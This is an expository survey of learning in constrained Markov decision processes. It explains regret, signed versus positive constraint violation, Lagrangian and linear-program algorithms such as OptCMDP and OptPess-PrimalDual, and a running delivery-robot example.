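# Regret and Constraint Violation Guarantees for Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes

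## Constrained decision problems and how violations are counted

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) models an agent that acts over a series of steps, collects reward, and must keep a cumulative cost within a limit on average. Operations researchers, roboticists and telecommunications engineers use it to pursue one objective while limiting another quantity, such as energy, time or risk. Eitan Altman's 1999 book is the classic treatment. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error because it has no model of its surroundings, a CMDP is a common way to express a safety requirement, such as not leaving the road too often while trying to reach a destination quickly.

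A planner with a full model can compute the best policy before acting, but a learner has to try some actions to find out which ones incur high costs, and any lost reward or constraint violation during those trials counts against it. Theoretical work therefore studies how much reward the agent gives up while it learns, how far it exceeds the constraint limits, and how many trials it needs before its policy is good. The results depend heavily on how these quantities are defined, so two papers that report the same rate of violation may be counting different things.

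### The model

A Markov decision process (MDP) has $S$ states and $A$ actions. In the tabular case both are finite, and few enough to keep a count for each pair. Time runs in episodes of $H$ steps. At step $h$ the agent sees its state $s$, picks an action $a$, receives a reward $r_h(s,a)$ between 0 and 1, and lands in a new state $s'$ with probability $p_h(s'\mid s,a)$. The constrained version attaches a second number to each action, a cost $c_h(s,a)$ between 0 and 1, and sets a budget $b$ for the total. A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives, for every state and step, a probability for each action. Let $V_r^\pi$ and $V_c^\pi$ stand for the expected total reward and expected total cost of one episode under $\pi$, from a fixed start. The problem is then

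$$\max_\pi V_r^\pi \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_c^\pi \le b .$$

When there are several costs, each has its own budget. Some papers minimise a cost instead of maximising a reward, or state the constraint as a second reward that must stay above a threshold. Flipping the sign converts one form into the other.

Suppose a delivery robot works in an office building, and each shift is one episode of $H = 20$ steps. The robot starts at a junction, goes either to the lobby or to a service corridor, and works there until the shift ends. At each step in the busy lobby, it completes a delivery with probability 0.7 and bumps into someone with probability 0.35. In the corridor, these probabilities are 0.5 and 0.15. A shift therefore yields on average 14 deliveries and 7 bumps in the lobby, or 10 deliveries and 3 bumps in the corridor. The budget is 5 bumps per shift.

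### Solving the problem when the model is known

Expected reward is an awkward function of the policy, because the probabilities of successive actions multiply. It becomes a simple one after a change of variables. The occupancy measure $q_h^\pi(s,a)$ is the probability that an agent following $\pi$ is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at step $h$; *A Sample-Efficient Algorithm for Episodic Finite-Horizon MDP with Constraints* (2020) describes the same number as the expected visits to the pair at that step. Total expected reward is the sum of $q_h(s,a)\,r_h(s,a)$ over all steps and pairs, and total expected cost is the same sum with $c$ in place of $r$. Both are linear in $q$. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, set out the linear program that follows. With a reward as the objective and a single cost it reads

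$$
\begin{aligned}
\max_{q \ge 0}\quad & \sum_{h,s,a} q_h(s,a)\, r_h(s,a) \\
\text{subject to}\quad & \sum_{h,s,a} q_h(s,a)\, c_h(s,a) \le b, \\
& \sum_a q_h(s,a) = \sum_{s',a'} p_{h-1}(s\mid s',a')\, q_{h-1}(s',a') \quad \text{for } h = 2,\dots,H \text{ and all } s, \\
& \sum_a q_1(s,a) = \mu(s) \quad \text{for all } s,
\end{aligned}
$$

where $\mu$ is the distribution of the starting state. The second constraint expresses conservation of flow: the probability of being in a state equals the probability of having arrived there. From a solution $q$ one recovers the policy by normalising, $\pi_h(a\mid s) = q_h(s,a) / \sum_{a'} q_h(s,a')$.

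For the robot, the program has one unknown, the probability $x$ of choosing the lobby. The program maximises $14x + 10(1-x)$ subject to $7x + 3(1-x) \le 5$. The solution is $x = 1/2$, which gives 12 deliveries and exactly 5 bumps in expectation. If the robot may not randomise, it has to take the corridor every time and makes 10 deliveries.

The feasible occupancy measures of an ordinary MDP form a polytope whose corners correspond to deterministic policies, and a linear objective always has an optimum at a corner. A budget constraint cuts the polytope and creates new corners on the edges between old ones. Each new corner is a mixture of the two deterministic policies at the ends of its edge. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves that a discounted problem with $M$ constraints has an optimal policy that uses at most $M$ more actions than a deterministic one. With a single budget,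 the agent therefore needs to randomize between two actions in at most one state.

Engineers may still dislike randomized policies, since a machine that acts at random is hard to explain or hold to account. But allowing only deterministic policies can reduce the achievable reward and makes the problem computationally harder. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), an expository essay, shows that even checking whether any deterministic policy meets the constraints is NP-hard. The proof uses the Hamiltonian cycle problem, the classic hard problem of deciding whether some closed route through a graph visits every vertex once. It builds a CMDP from the graph so that a feasible deterministic policy exists exactly when such a route does.

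### Why backward induction fails

The usual way to solve an MDP is backward induction, which finds the best action in each state at the last step, records its value, then moves back a step and repeats. The method relies on Bellman's principle that the best way to continue from a state does not depend on how the agent got there or what it would have done elsewhere. This principle can fail when the expected total cost is limited, because the cost the agent may incur in one state then depends on how much it expects to incur in the others.

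*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* gives a two-state example in which the best policy depends on how often the agent starts in each state. Only the first step matters. An agent that starts on the right receives a reward of 1 and gains one unit of credit. An agent that starts on the left can stay, which changes neither reward nor credit, or move right, which gives a reward of 1 and uses one unit of credit. The constraint is that expected credit must not fall below zero. If every episode starts on the left, the agent must always stay. If three episodes in four start on the left, its best policy there is to stay with probability 2/3 and move otherwise. The left state is the same in both cases, but in the second the agent can use the credit it gains when it starts on the right.

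An unconstrained MDP always has a policy that is optimal from every starting state, but a constrained MDP (CMDP) may not. Tercan and Ozay (2025) start from this difference in *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. When the distribution of starting states changes, one must either solve the CMDP again or accept a bound on how much the old policy loses. Learning theorems generally avoid this problem by assuming the same starting distribution in every episode.

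The optimal policy can also look wrong partway through the shift. Once the coin has sent the robot into the lobby, its expected number of bumps for the shift is 7, and a planner who started planning at that point with a budget of 5 would find no feasible policy. *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) proved that in some constrained problems even the unique optimal policy violates Bellman's principle, and that this does not happen when the constraints apply to each sample path rather than to expectations.

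### A price on the budget

There is a way to get backward induction back. Instead of forbidding overspending, one charges for it. The Lagrangian is

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = V_r^\pi + \lambda\,(b - V_c^\pi), \qquad \lambda \ge 0,$$

where the multiplier $\lambda$ is a price in units of reward per unit of cost. For a fixed $\lambda$, maximising over policies is an ordinary MDP with reward $r - \lambda c$. Strong duality says that a suitable price loses nothing:

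$$\max_\pi \min_{\lambda\ge 0} L(\pi,\lambda) \;=\; \min_{\lambda\ge 0}\max_\pi L(\pi,\lambda) \;=\; V_r^{\pi^*},$$

with $\pi^*$ the best policy within budget. This holds although $V_r^\pi$ is not concave in $\pi$, because the problem is linear in the occupancy measure. Primal-dual methods build on it by alternately improving the policy and adjusting the price.

In the robot's case, the lobby scores $14 - 2\lambda$ and the corridor $10 + 2\lambda$. The larger of the two is smallest at $\lambda^* = 1$, where both equal 12, the true optimum, and one bump is worth one delivery. But the optimal multiplier does not identify the optimal policy, a problem that *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* discusses at length. At $\lambda^*$, the lobby, the corridor and every mixture of them score the same, so a solver that maximises $L(\pi,\lambda^*)$ may well return the lobby, which is two bumps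 over budget. A method that keeps adjusting $\lambda$ up and down around 1 will tend to switch between the two routes.

How large can the price get? The Slater condition requires that some policy meet the budget with room to spare, and the Slater margin is the largest such room,

$$\rho = \max_\pi\,(b - V_c^\pi) > 0 .$$

Let $\bar\pi$ be a policy that attains it. By duality $V_r^{\pi^*}$ is the maximum of $L(\pi,\lambda^*)$ over all policies, so it is at least $L(\bar\pi,\lambda^*) = V_r^{\bar\pi} + \lambda^*\rho$. Rearranging gives

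$$\lambda^* \;\le\; \frac{V_r^{\pi^*} - V_r^{\bar\pi}}{\rho} \;\le\; \frac{H}{\rho},$$

since no policy can earn more than $H$. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, prove the bound in this episodic form. The same few lines, with $1/(1-\gamma)$ in place of $H$, serve problems that discount future reward by a factor $\gamma$ at each step, in *Towards Painless Policy Optimization for Constrained MDPs* (2022), and, for agents that observe only part of the state, in *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026).

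For the robot, $\rho = 2$. The first inequality gives a bound of $(12-10)/2 = 1$, which is exact, and the second gives 10. A learner that does not know the values in the numerator has to use the looser bound, which is why $H/\rho$ appears in so many guarantees. Other papers write $\zeta$ or $\Xi$ for the margin, and Efroni and colleagues use $\rho$ for the ratio that bounds the multiplier.

Duality does not need the Slater condition. Müller, Ramponi and colleagues (2023) observe in *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* that linear constraints on a polytope are enough, but that the bound on the multiplier fails without the condition. If the budget were cut to 3 bumps, the corridor would meet it exactly and the margin would be zero. The lobby would then score $14 - 4\lambda$ and the corridor 10, so every multiplier $\lambda \geq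 1$ would be optimal and the optimal multipliers would have no upper bound.

### Regret and the ways to count violation

A learner does not know $p$, $r$ or $c$. In episode $k$ it commits to a policy $\pi_k$, plays it once, observes what happens, and revises. After $K$ episodes its regret is the reward it has lost compared with always playing $\pi^*$:

$$\text{Regret}(K) = \sum_{k=1}^K \big(V_r^{\pi^*} - V_r^{\pi_k}\big).$$

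For the budget there are two sums in common use. With $[x]_+ = \max\{0,x\}$,

$$\text{Signed violation}(K) = \sum_{k=1}^K \big(V_c^{\pi_k} - b\big), \qquad \text{Positive violation}(K) = \sum_{k=1}^K \big[V_c^{\pi_k} - b\big]_+ .$$

With several costs one takes the worst of them. A stricter demand does away with sums. Zero violation, in the form that Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, gave it, requires

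$$\Pr\big(V_c^{\pi_k} \le b \ \text{ for every } k \le K\big) \ge 1-\delta .$$

Suppose now that the robot alternates between the lobby on odd shifts and the corridor on even ones. Its expected cost is 7 in the lobby and 3 in the corridor, against a budget of 5, so the terms of the signed sum alternate between +2 and −2 and cancel. After 1,000 episodes, the signed violation is 0, but the positive violation is 1,000 because each of the 500 lobby shifts exceeds the budget by 2. The table compares this robot with three others.

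| Behaviour over 1,000 shifts | Regret | Signed violation | Positive violation | Every policy within budget? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternates lobby and corridor | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | No |
| Tosses a fair coin at each junction | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Always takes the corridor | 2,000 | −2,000 | 0 | Yes |
| Always takes the lobby | −2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | No |

The alternating robot scores perfectly on regret and signed violation, although it breaks the budget every second shift. Efroni and colleagues pointed out this cancellation of errors. A bound on the positive sum implies the same bound on the signed sum, but the converse is false. The positive sum is the better measure for a machine that can hurt someone, because being overly careful one day does not undo a crash the day before. The signed sum suits budgets that carry over, such as a monthly energy allowance.

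Regret can cancel too. It is negative in any episode where the learner beats $\pi^*$, and some authors therefore sum only the positive parts of the reward loss as well. Duality limits how much the cancellation can conceal. For any policy,

$$V_r^{\pi} - V_r^{\pi^*} \;\le\; \lambda^*\,\big(V_c^\pi - b\big),$$

so a policy can outperform the optimum only by overspending, and then by at most the price times the excess. *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (2026) uses this in the one-step setting of bandit problems to bound what negative-regret rounds can hide. Summed over episodes, the positive-part regret is at most the ordinary regret plus $\lambda^*$ times the positive violation. A learner with small regret and small positive violation therefore has no large hidden losses. The alternating robot meets the inequality with equality: it loses 2 deliveries in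 each of 500 corridor shifts, 1,000 in all, and that is $0 + 1 \times 1{,}000$.

Papers name these sums inconsistently, so the name alone doesn't show which one a theorem bounds. The positive sum is also called "strong" or "hard" violation, and the signed sum is called "weak" or "soft" violation. A third variant, $\big[\sum_k (V_c^{\pi_k}-b)\big]_+$, takes the positive part after summing. It resembles the positive sum in notation but still lets episodes offset one another. *Constrained Online Learning with Noisy Constraint Values* (2026) notes that it uses CCV (cumulative constraint violation) for this third quantity, while several related papers use CCV for the sum of positive parts. The "bounded violation" of Liu and colleagues also takes the positive part after summing.

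### What a budget on expected cost permits

All of these measures, including zero violation, use $V_c^{\pi_k}$, the cost that a policy incurs on average over its own randomness and the environment's, not the cost that actually occurs. In the first two rows of the table, the alternating robot and the coin-tossing robot both spend about half their shifts in the lobby, and a bystander there would see much the same bumps from either. The alternating robot scores 1,000 and the coin-tossing robot scores 0 only because the alternating robot makes its choice before each episode and the coin-tossing robot makes its choice during it.

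A single episode of a "safe" policy can thus go far over budget. A robot that bumped into someone at all 20 steps in a quarter of its shifts, and at none in the rest, would average exactly 5 collisions per shift and satisfy the constraint. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) gives a starker example with a budget of 25, in which 90% of episodes have zero cost and 10% have a cost of 100, so the mean is only 10. In the paper's simulated navigation tasks, policies trained with one standard algorithm had an average cost of 19 against the budget of 25, but their worst 10% of episodes averaged 139. Constraints that must hold at every step, or in every episode, are different and harder to satisfy.

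### Learning from visit counts

Before each episode a tabular learner has a count $n_h(s,a)$ of how often it has taken action $a$ in state $s$ at step $h$, together with the average reward, average cost and observed frequency of each next state. The averages are unreliable where the count is low. Concentration inequalities, which limit how far a sample average strays from its mean, turn the count into an interval. Liu and colleagues use the radius

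$$\beta_h(s,a) = \sqrt{\frac{Z}{\max\{n_h(s,a),\,1\}}}, \qquad Z = \log\frac{16\,S^2 A H K}{\delta}.$$

The robot has three states (junction, lobby, corridor) and two actions. With $K = 100{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.01$, $Z$ is about 24.8. After 100 visits the radius is 0.5, which barely narrows down a probability. After 10,000 visits, 100 times as many, the radius is ten times smaller, at 0.05.

The learner must then choose which end of the interval to plan with. Optimism about reward means using the upper end, which makes rarely tried actions look attractive, so the agent tries them. For costs, either end can be used. Efroni and colleagues are optimistic about costs too, which means using the lower end. The true optimal policy then always appears to satisfy the constraint, so the planner always has a policy to choose, but the one it chooses may violate the constraint. Pessimism uses the upper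 end, so any policy that appears to satisfy the constraint does satisfy it. The drawback is that a pessimistic robot in the example cannot at first show that any route is safe. The corridor counts as safe only when its upper estimate is at most 0.25 bumps per step. If its average has settled at 0.15, the radius must fall to 0.1, which takes about 2,500 visits. This is why methods with zero violation start from a safe baseline policy supplied in advance. The algorithm of Liu and colleagues is even more cautious, multiplying the radius for costs by $1 + HS$ to cover errors in the estimated transitions as well.

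The probability $1-\delta$ applies to the run as a whole. The proofs add up the chances that each interval, across all pairs, steps and episodes, misses the true value, and they set the radius so that the total stays below $\delta$. This is why $S$, $A$, $H$ and $K$ all appear inside the logarithm. If no interval fails, the stated bounds hold throughout. In the remaining fraction $\delta$ of runs, the theorem gives no guarantee, and the agent may exceed the budget in every episode. Because $\delta$ is also inside the logarithm, going from one failed run in 100 to one in 10,000 widens the robot's intervals by only about 9 percent. The guarantee does not cover the share of episodes whose actual cost stays under budget.

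Most bounds in the field grow like $\sqrt K$ because the radius shrinks with repeated visits. The error in an episode is roughly the sum of the radii along the agent's path. The $n$-th visit to a pair contributes an amount proportional to $1/\sqrt n$, and $\sum_{n=1}^{K} 1/\sqrt n$ is at most $2\sqrt K$. The notation $\tilde O(\sqrt K)$ omits constants and logarithmic factors.

A total violation of $C\sqrt K$ grows without limit, but the average per episode, $C/\sqrt K$, shrinks to zero. If $C = 50$, the total may reach 5,000 after 10,000 episodes, or 0.5 per episode, and 50,000 after a million, or 0.05 per episode. Müller and colleagues show in their 2023 paper that such a bound on positive violation also limits how many episodes can exceed the budget by $\varepsilon$ or more, to at most $C\sqrt K/\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 1$, that is up to half of the first 10,000 episodes but no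 more than 5 percent of the first million. A signed bound does not limit the number of such episodes, since the alternating robot's signed violation never rises above 2 even though it exceeds the budget in half its shifts.

The constant in a violation bound matters as much as the rate. No episode can exceed the budget by more than $H$, so the total violation over $K$ episodes is at most $HK$, and a bound of $C\sqrt K$ improves on this only when $K > (C/H)^2$. For the robot, a constant of 2,000 would make the bound uninformative for the first 10,000 shifts.

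## Optimistic algorithms that allow some violation

In 2020 Efroni and colleagues analysed four algorithms for learning in a CMDP, and much later work starts from one of them. OptCMDP and OptCMDP-bonus solve a linear program before every episode, and their positive violation grows like $\sqrt K$. OptDual-CMDP and OptPrimalDual-CMDP instead adjust a Lagrange multiplier on the cost constraint. They need less computation, but their $\sqrt K$ bounds cover only signed violation. All four plan with optimistic costs, so the agent can exceed the budget while it learns.

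Optimism about reward alone is not enough to keep a learner within its budget. *Learning in Markov Decision Processes under Constraints* (Singh, Gupta and Shroff, 2020) gives an example with two states. Each step in the second state yields a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, and the first state yields neither. One action in the first state leads to the second with an unknown probability $\theta > 1/2$, and every other action switches states with probability 1/2. A standard optimistic learner settles on the first of these actions and then spends a share $2\theta/(1+2\theta)$ of its time in the second state. With $\theta = 0.75$ the share is 60 percent, so an agent with an average budget of 0.55 per step would exceed it indefinitely. The planner therefore has to take the budget into account, which requires choosing an estimate of the cost.

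### Planning with the most favourable plausible model

Before each episode OptCMDP builds a set of models that fit the data so far. Rewards and costs have an obvious favourable end, so the planner uses $\tilde r = \hat r + \beta$ and $\tilde c = \hat c - \beta$, where the hats mark sample averages and $\beta$ is the confidence radius. Transition probabilities have no such end. A higher chance of reaching one state means a lower chance of reaching another, and which of the two helps depends on the policy. The planner therefore chooses the policy and the transition model together:

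$$\max_{\pi,\ \tilde p \,\in\, B_k} V_{\tilde r}^{\pi}(\tilde p) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_{\tilde c}^{\pi}(\tilde p) \le b,$$

where $B_k$ contains every transition model whose entries all lie within their confidence intervals.

This problem multiplies one unknown by another, so the linear program of the previous section no longer fits. Efroni and colleagues restore linearity with a larger set of variables. Let $z_h(s,a,s')$ be the probability that the agent is in $s$ at step $h$, takes $a$ and lands in $s'$. The confidence interval for each transition then becomes a pair of linear constraints,

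$$(\hat p_h - \beta^p_h)\sum_{y} z_h(s,a,y) \;\le\; z_h(s,a,s') \;\le\; (\hat p_h + \beta^p_h)\sum_{y} z_h(s,a,y),$$

with $\hat p_h$ and $\beta^p_h$ taken at $(s,a,s')$. Summing the solution over $s'$ and normalising gives the policy. The agent plays it for one episode, adds what it saw to its counts, and solves the program again.

Suppose every radius for the delivery robot's rewards and costs has shrunk to 0.05 and the averages happen to be exact. The robot's moves are deterministic, so transition errors hardly matter. Over 20 steps, the optimistic cost estimate for each route is one bump too low, at 6 for the lobby and 2 for the corridor. The program then sends the robot to the lobby with probability 0.75, since $6 \times 0.75 + 2 \times 0.25 = 5$. The true expected cost is 6, which exceeds the budget by one bump, or 20 steps times the radius of 0.05. When the radius falls to 0.005, the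 lobby probability falls to 0.525 and the excess to 0.1.

The program has on the order of $S^2AH$ variables and as many constraints. With 1,000 states, 10 actions and 100 steps, that is a billion of each, for every episode. OptCMDP-bonus reduces the count to the order of $SAH$, a million in this case. It plans with the average transition probabilities and makes up for their errors by enlarging the bonus on rewards and costs to

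$$b_h(s,a) \approx \beta_h(s,a) + H\sum_{s'}\beta^p_h(s,a,s').$$

The factor $H$ appears because a wrong transition can change the value of all the remaining steps. Only one CMDP remains, and the ordinary linear program solves it.

The larger bonus can push an episode's estimated cost down to the order of $-\sqrt S H^2$, even though its true cost lies between 0 and $H$. In an unconstrained problem, the planner would truncate each impossible value to the nearest possible one during backward induction. A CMDP planner cannot rely on backward induction, and Efroni and colleagues did not find a way to impose the same truncation on occupancy measures. They left open whether a polynomial-time method exists.

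### Why both errors grow like $\sqrt K$

The proof for OptCMDP assumes that every confidence interval contains its true value, which happens with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the whole run. The true transition model then belongs to $B_k$ in every episode. Under that model and the optimistic costs, the optimal policy $\pi^*$ appears to cost no more than it really does, so it meets the budget in the planner's program. The planner could have chosen $\pi^*$ and found something that looked at least as good. Writing $\tilde V$ for values under the chosen model, this gives $\tilde V_r^{\pi_k} \ge V_r^{\pi^*}$, and the program itself enforces $\tilde V_c^{\pi_k} \le b$. It follows that

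$$\big[V_r^{\pi^*} - V_r^{\pi_k}\big]_+ \le \big|\tilde V_r^{\pi_k} - V_r^{\pi_k}\big|, \qquad \big[V_c^{\pi_k} - b\big]_+ \le \big|V_c^{\pi_k} - \tilde V_c^{\pi_k}\big| .$$

Each right-hand side is the difference between the values of the same policy under the chosen model and under the true model. This difference comes only from estimation errors along the agent's path. The confidence widths bound those errors, and by the visit-count argument of the previous section, their total grows like $\sqrt K$. Because the two inequalities hold in each episode separately, the bound doesn't rely on cautious episodes to offset unsafe ones, and so it covers positive violation.

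The theorem puts both the positive-part regret and the positive violation at

$$\tilde O\Big(\sqrt{S\mathcal N H^4 K} + (\sqrt{\mathcal N}+H)\,H^2SA\Big),$$

where $\mathcal N$ counts the non-zero transition probabilities across state-action pairs. Liu and colleagues replace $\mathcal N$ with its ceiling $S^2A$, which turns the leading term into $H^2\sqrt{S^3AK}$. The bonus version has the same leading term, but its second term is $S^2H^4A(\mathcal N H+S)$.

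For the robot, $S=3$, $A=2$, $H=20$ and $\mathcal N=6$. Without constants and logarithms, the leading term is about $1{,}700\sqrt K$. No policy of this robot exceeds the budget by more than 2 bumps per shift, so even a robot that always took the lobby would stay below that term for the first 720,000 shifts. The second term adds about 54,000 for OptCMDP and 354 million for the bonus version. These figures are worst-case upper bounds, not predictions of the robot's behavior, but they show how little the theorem for the bonus version, which needs less computation, guarantees over any realistic run.

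The argument assumes only that some policy meets the budget, and it doesn't use the Slater margin. The theorem would still apply, with the same constants, if the robot's budget were cut to 3 bumps, which leaves no margin. With that budget, a planner that used its averages without optimism would find no feasible policy once the corridor's average rose to 0.16 bumps per step, because every route would then seem to exceed 3 bumps. Singh and colleagues point out that such a planner can face an infeasible problem for arbitrarily long periods, and that an earlier method of this kind had to assume strict feasibility and force occasional random exploration.

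### Replacing the linear program with a price

OptDual-CMDP avoids the constrained program. At the current price $\lambda_k$ it solves an ordinary optimistic MDP with reward $\tilde r - \lambda_k\tilde c$, for which backward induction works. The agent plays the resulting policy, and the price moves in proportion to the estimated excess. With a single budget the update is

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \Big[\lambda_k + \frac{\Lambda}{H\sqrt K}\big(\tilde V_c^{\pi_k} - b\big)\Big]_+, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{V_r^{\pi^*}-V_r^{\bar\pi}}{b - V_c^{\bar\pi}},$$

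where $\bar\pi$ is a policy with room to spare. The ratio $\Lambda$ is the ceiling on the optimal multiplier derived in the previous section, so this method does need the Slater condition. It also needs a value for $\Lambda$ in advance to set the size of its steps.

OptPrimalDual-CMDP does still less work per episode. It only evaluates the current policy, using bonuses and average transitions, to obtain a score $Q_h(s,a)$ for each action: the expected reward from that point on minus the price times the expected cost. It then shifts probability towards actions with higher scores,

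$$\pi_{k+1,h}(a\mid s) \;\propto\; \pi_{k,h}(a\mid s)\,\exp\big(\eta\, Q_h(s,a)\big),$$

where $\eta$ is a step size, and moves the price as before. The algorithm keeps the price between 0 and $\Lambda$. Without an upper limit the scores could grow without bound, and with too low a limit the price could not enforce the budget. Because policy evaluation works backwards one step at a time, truncating impossible values is easy here.

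These methods can keep violating the constraint even with perfect estimates. Suppose that the robot already knows every expected value, so that only the Lagrange multiplier has to adjust, and let $K = 100{,}000$. For this robot $\Lambda = 1$, and one bump of excess moves the multiplier by $1/6{,}325$. The multiplier starts at 0, and the lobby remains the better choice until the multiplier reaches 1, which takes about 3,160 shifts. Then one corridor shift lowers the multiplier below 1, the next lobby shift raises it above 1, and the robot alternates until the end. Its signed violation stays near 6,300, which is $H\sqrt K$, but its positive violation keeps growing by an average of one bump per shift and reaches about 103,000.

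The limitation also shows in the proof. At price $\lambda_k$ the chosen policy scores at least as well as $\pi^*$, and a standard result on gradient steps compares the moving prices with any fixed price $\lambda$. Together they give

$$\sum_{k=1}^K\big(V_r^{\pi^*}-V_r^{\pi_k}\big) + \lambda\sum_{k=1}^K\big(V_c^{\pi_k}-b\big) \;\le\; \tilde O(\sqrt K)$$

when all quantities other than $K$ are held fixed. Setting $\lambda = 0$ bounds the regret. For the violation one takes a $\lambda$ above $\lambda^*$. Duality prevents the regret from falling below $-\lambda^*$ times the violation, so a violation much larger than $\sqrt K$ would break the inequality. A bound on positive violation would need a $\lambda$ that is large in unsafe episodes and zero in the others, but the inequality holds only for a price that stays fixed throughout the run.

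Efroni and colleagues suspected that a cleverer analysis would not remove the gap. Müller, Alatur and colleagues agree, and attribute the gap to oscillation, in which the individual policies keep circling the optimum while their average approaches it. The 2020 paper therefore left open whether any Lagrangian algorithm can keep positive violation sublinear in an unknown CMDP. Müller, Ramponi and colleagues later gave a first positive answer for a dual method, and Müller, Alatur and colleagues gave one for a primal-dual method. The question mattered in practice because many algorithms for large problems are Lagrangian, while the linear programs require too much computation as the number of states grows.

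### Tightening the budget at first

Liu and colleagues asked in 2021 whether the total violation has to grow at all. Their OptPess-PrimalDual keeps the optimistic costs and the price, but it aims at a stricter budget, $b - \epsilon_k$, and relaxes it as data accumulate. The tightening is

$$\epsilon_k = 5H^2\sqrt{S^3A}\;\frac{\log(k/\delta')+1}{\sqrt{k\log(k/\delta')}}, \qquad \delta' = \frac{\delta}{16S^2AH},$$

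which shrinks roughly like $1/\sqrt k$. The multiplier follows

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \big[\lambda_k + \hat V_c^{\pi_k} + \epsilon_k - b\big]_+ ,$$

where $\hat V_c$ is the optimistic estimate of cost. The policy update divides $\lambda_k$ by a factor that grows like $\sqrt k$ before using it as a price.

The multiplier works as a running account of overspending against the stricter budget. Adding up its updates gives

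$$\sum_{k=1}^K\big(\hat V_c^{\pi_k}-b\big) \;\le\; \lambda_{K+1} - \sum_{k=1}^K\epsilon_k .$$

True costs exceed their estimates by at most about $8H^2\sqrt{S^3AK\log(K/\delta')}$ in total, and the multiplier grows no faster than about $8H^2\sqrt K$. The tightenings sum to about $10H^2\sqrt{S^3AK\log(K/\delta')}$, which eventually outweighs both and leaves a violation bound that does not depend on $K$.

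The stricter budget reduces the reward. Suppose that some policy has expected cost $c^0 < b$. Mixing it into $\pi^*$ with probability $\epsilon_k/(b-c^0)$ brings the expected cost within the stricter budget $b-\epsilon_k$ and lowers the reward by at most $H\epsilon_k/(b-c^0)$. Summing this loss over episodes gives a regret of $\tilde O\big(\tfrac{H^3}{b-c^0}\sqrt{S^3AK}\big)$. The leading term is $H/(b-c^0)$ times that of OptCMDP, a factor of 10 for the robot.

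The algorithm uses $c^0$ in its formulas, so it requires as input a cost level that some policy achieves, but not the policy itself. For example, an engineer might know from another building that 3 bumps per shift are achievable without knowing which route achieves this. If the engineer also has the policy, OptPess-LP, from the same paper, guarantees zero violation.

The size of the constant weakens the result as a safety guarantee. The argument works only once $\epsilon_k$ has fallen to half of $b-c^0$, because the stricter problem may have no solution before then. For the robot, with $c^0=3$ and $\delta = 0.01$, that takes roughly 8 billion shifts. The theorem allows for the largest possible excess in every one of those shifts, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm breaks the constraint in early episodes.

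The bound's other weakness is that it covers the positive part of the signed sum. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (Zuo, Wang and He, 2026) explains why the argument does not extend to positive violation. The argument compares the total margin with the total error, so a large margin in one episode can offset an excess in another. The Lagrange multiplier still oscillates, and a robot that alternated between the lobby and the corridor would satisfy the theorem.

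### The bounds side by side

The table gives the leading terms for a single budget, without logarithms.

| Algorithm | Regret | Violation bound | Violation counted | Work before each episode | Must know in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OptCMDP | $\sqrt{S\mathcal N H^4K}$ | $\sqrt{S\mathcal N H^4K}$ | Positive | Linear program, about $S^2AH$ variables | Nothing |
| OptCMDP-bonus | $\sqrt{S\mathcal N H^4K}$ | $\sqrt{S\mathcal N H^4K}$ | Positive | Linear program, about $SAH$ variables | Nothing |
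| OptDual-CMDP | $\sqrt{S\mathcal N H^4K}+\Lambda H\sqrt K$ | $(1+\tfrac1\Lambda)\sqrt{S\mathcal N H^4K}$ | Signed | Backward induction over a set of models | $\Lambda$ |
| OptPrimalDual-CMDP | $\sqrt{S\mathcal N H^4K}+(1+\Lambda)H^2\sqrt K$ | $(1+\tfrac1\Lambda)\sqrt{S\mathcal N H^4K}+H^2\sqrt K$ | Signed | Evaluation of one policy | $\Lambda$ |
| OptPess-PrimalDual | $\tfrac{H^3}{b-c^0}\sqrt{S^3AK}$ | Constant in $K$ | Signed, positive part of the sum | Backward induction on one model | $c^0$ |

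*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2026) achieves a learning error of $\sqrt{SAH^3K}$ in both regret and signed violation, which matches the lower bound for unconstrained problems. This is smaller than the earlier $H^2\sqrt{S^3AK}$ by a factor of $S\sqrt H$, about 13 for the robot.

They also explain why earlier proofs give bounds that are looser by a factor of $\sqrt S$. The estimated values depend on the same data as the estimated transitions, so those proofs bound the worst possible combination of errors over all next states. Unconstrained theory has two ways to avoid this, but both fail in a CMDP. One assumes that the optimal policy is the best choice at every later step, which may not hold under a budget. The other relies on backward induction, where the values from step $h+1$ onwards do not depend on the transition estimates at step $h$.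 This independence fails when a budget covers the whole episode, because the policy at every step then depends on all the estimates.

Liu, Li and Yang avoid the second obstacle by using a Lagrange multiplier. For any fixed multiplier, planning is again backward induction, and they round the multiplier to a grid so that the proof only has to cover finitely many values. Before each episode, the algorithm runs many rounds of multiplier updates on the estimated model, and the agent plays a mixture of the resulting policies. The bounds contain further terms that shrink only as the number of rounds grows, so the improved dependence on $S$ and $H$ requires more computation.

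Other papers change the type of violation or the setting. Zuo and colleagues list a rate of $\sqrt K$ for both positive-part regret and positive violation in *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (2024). Efroni and colleagues had obtained that rate only with linear programs. *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment* (2025) extends the primal-dual approach to random, unknown budgets, with the same leading regret term, $\sqrt{S\mathcal N H^4K}$.

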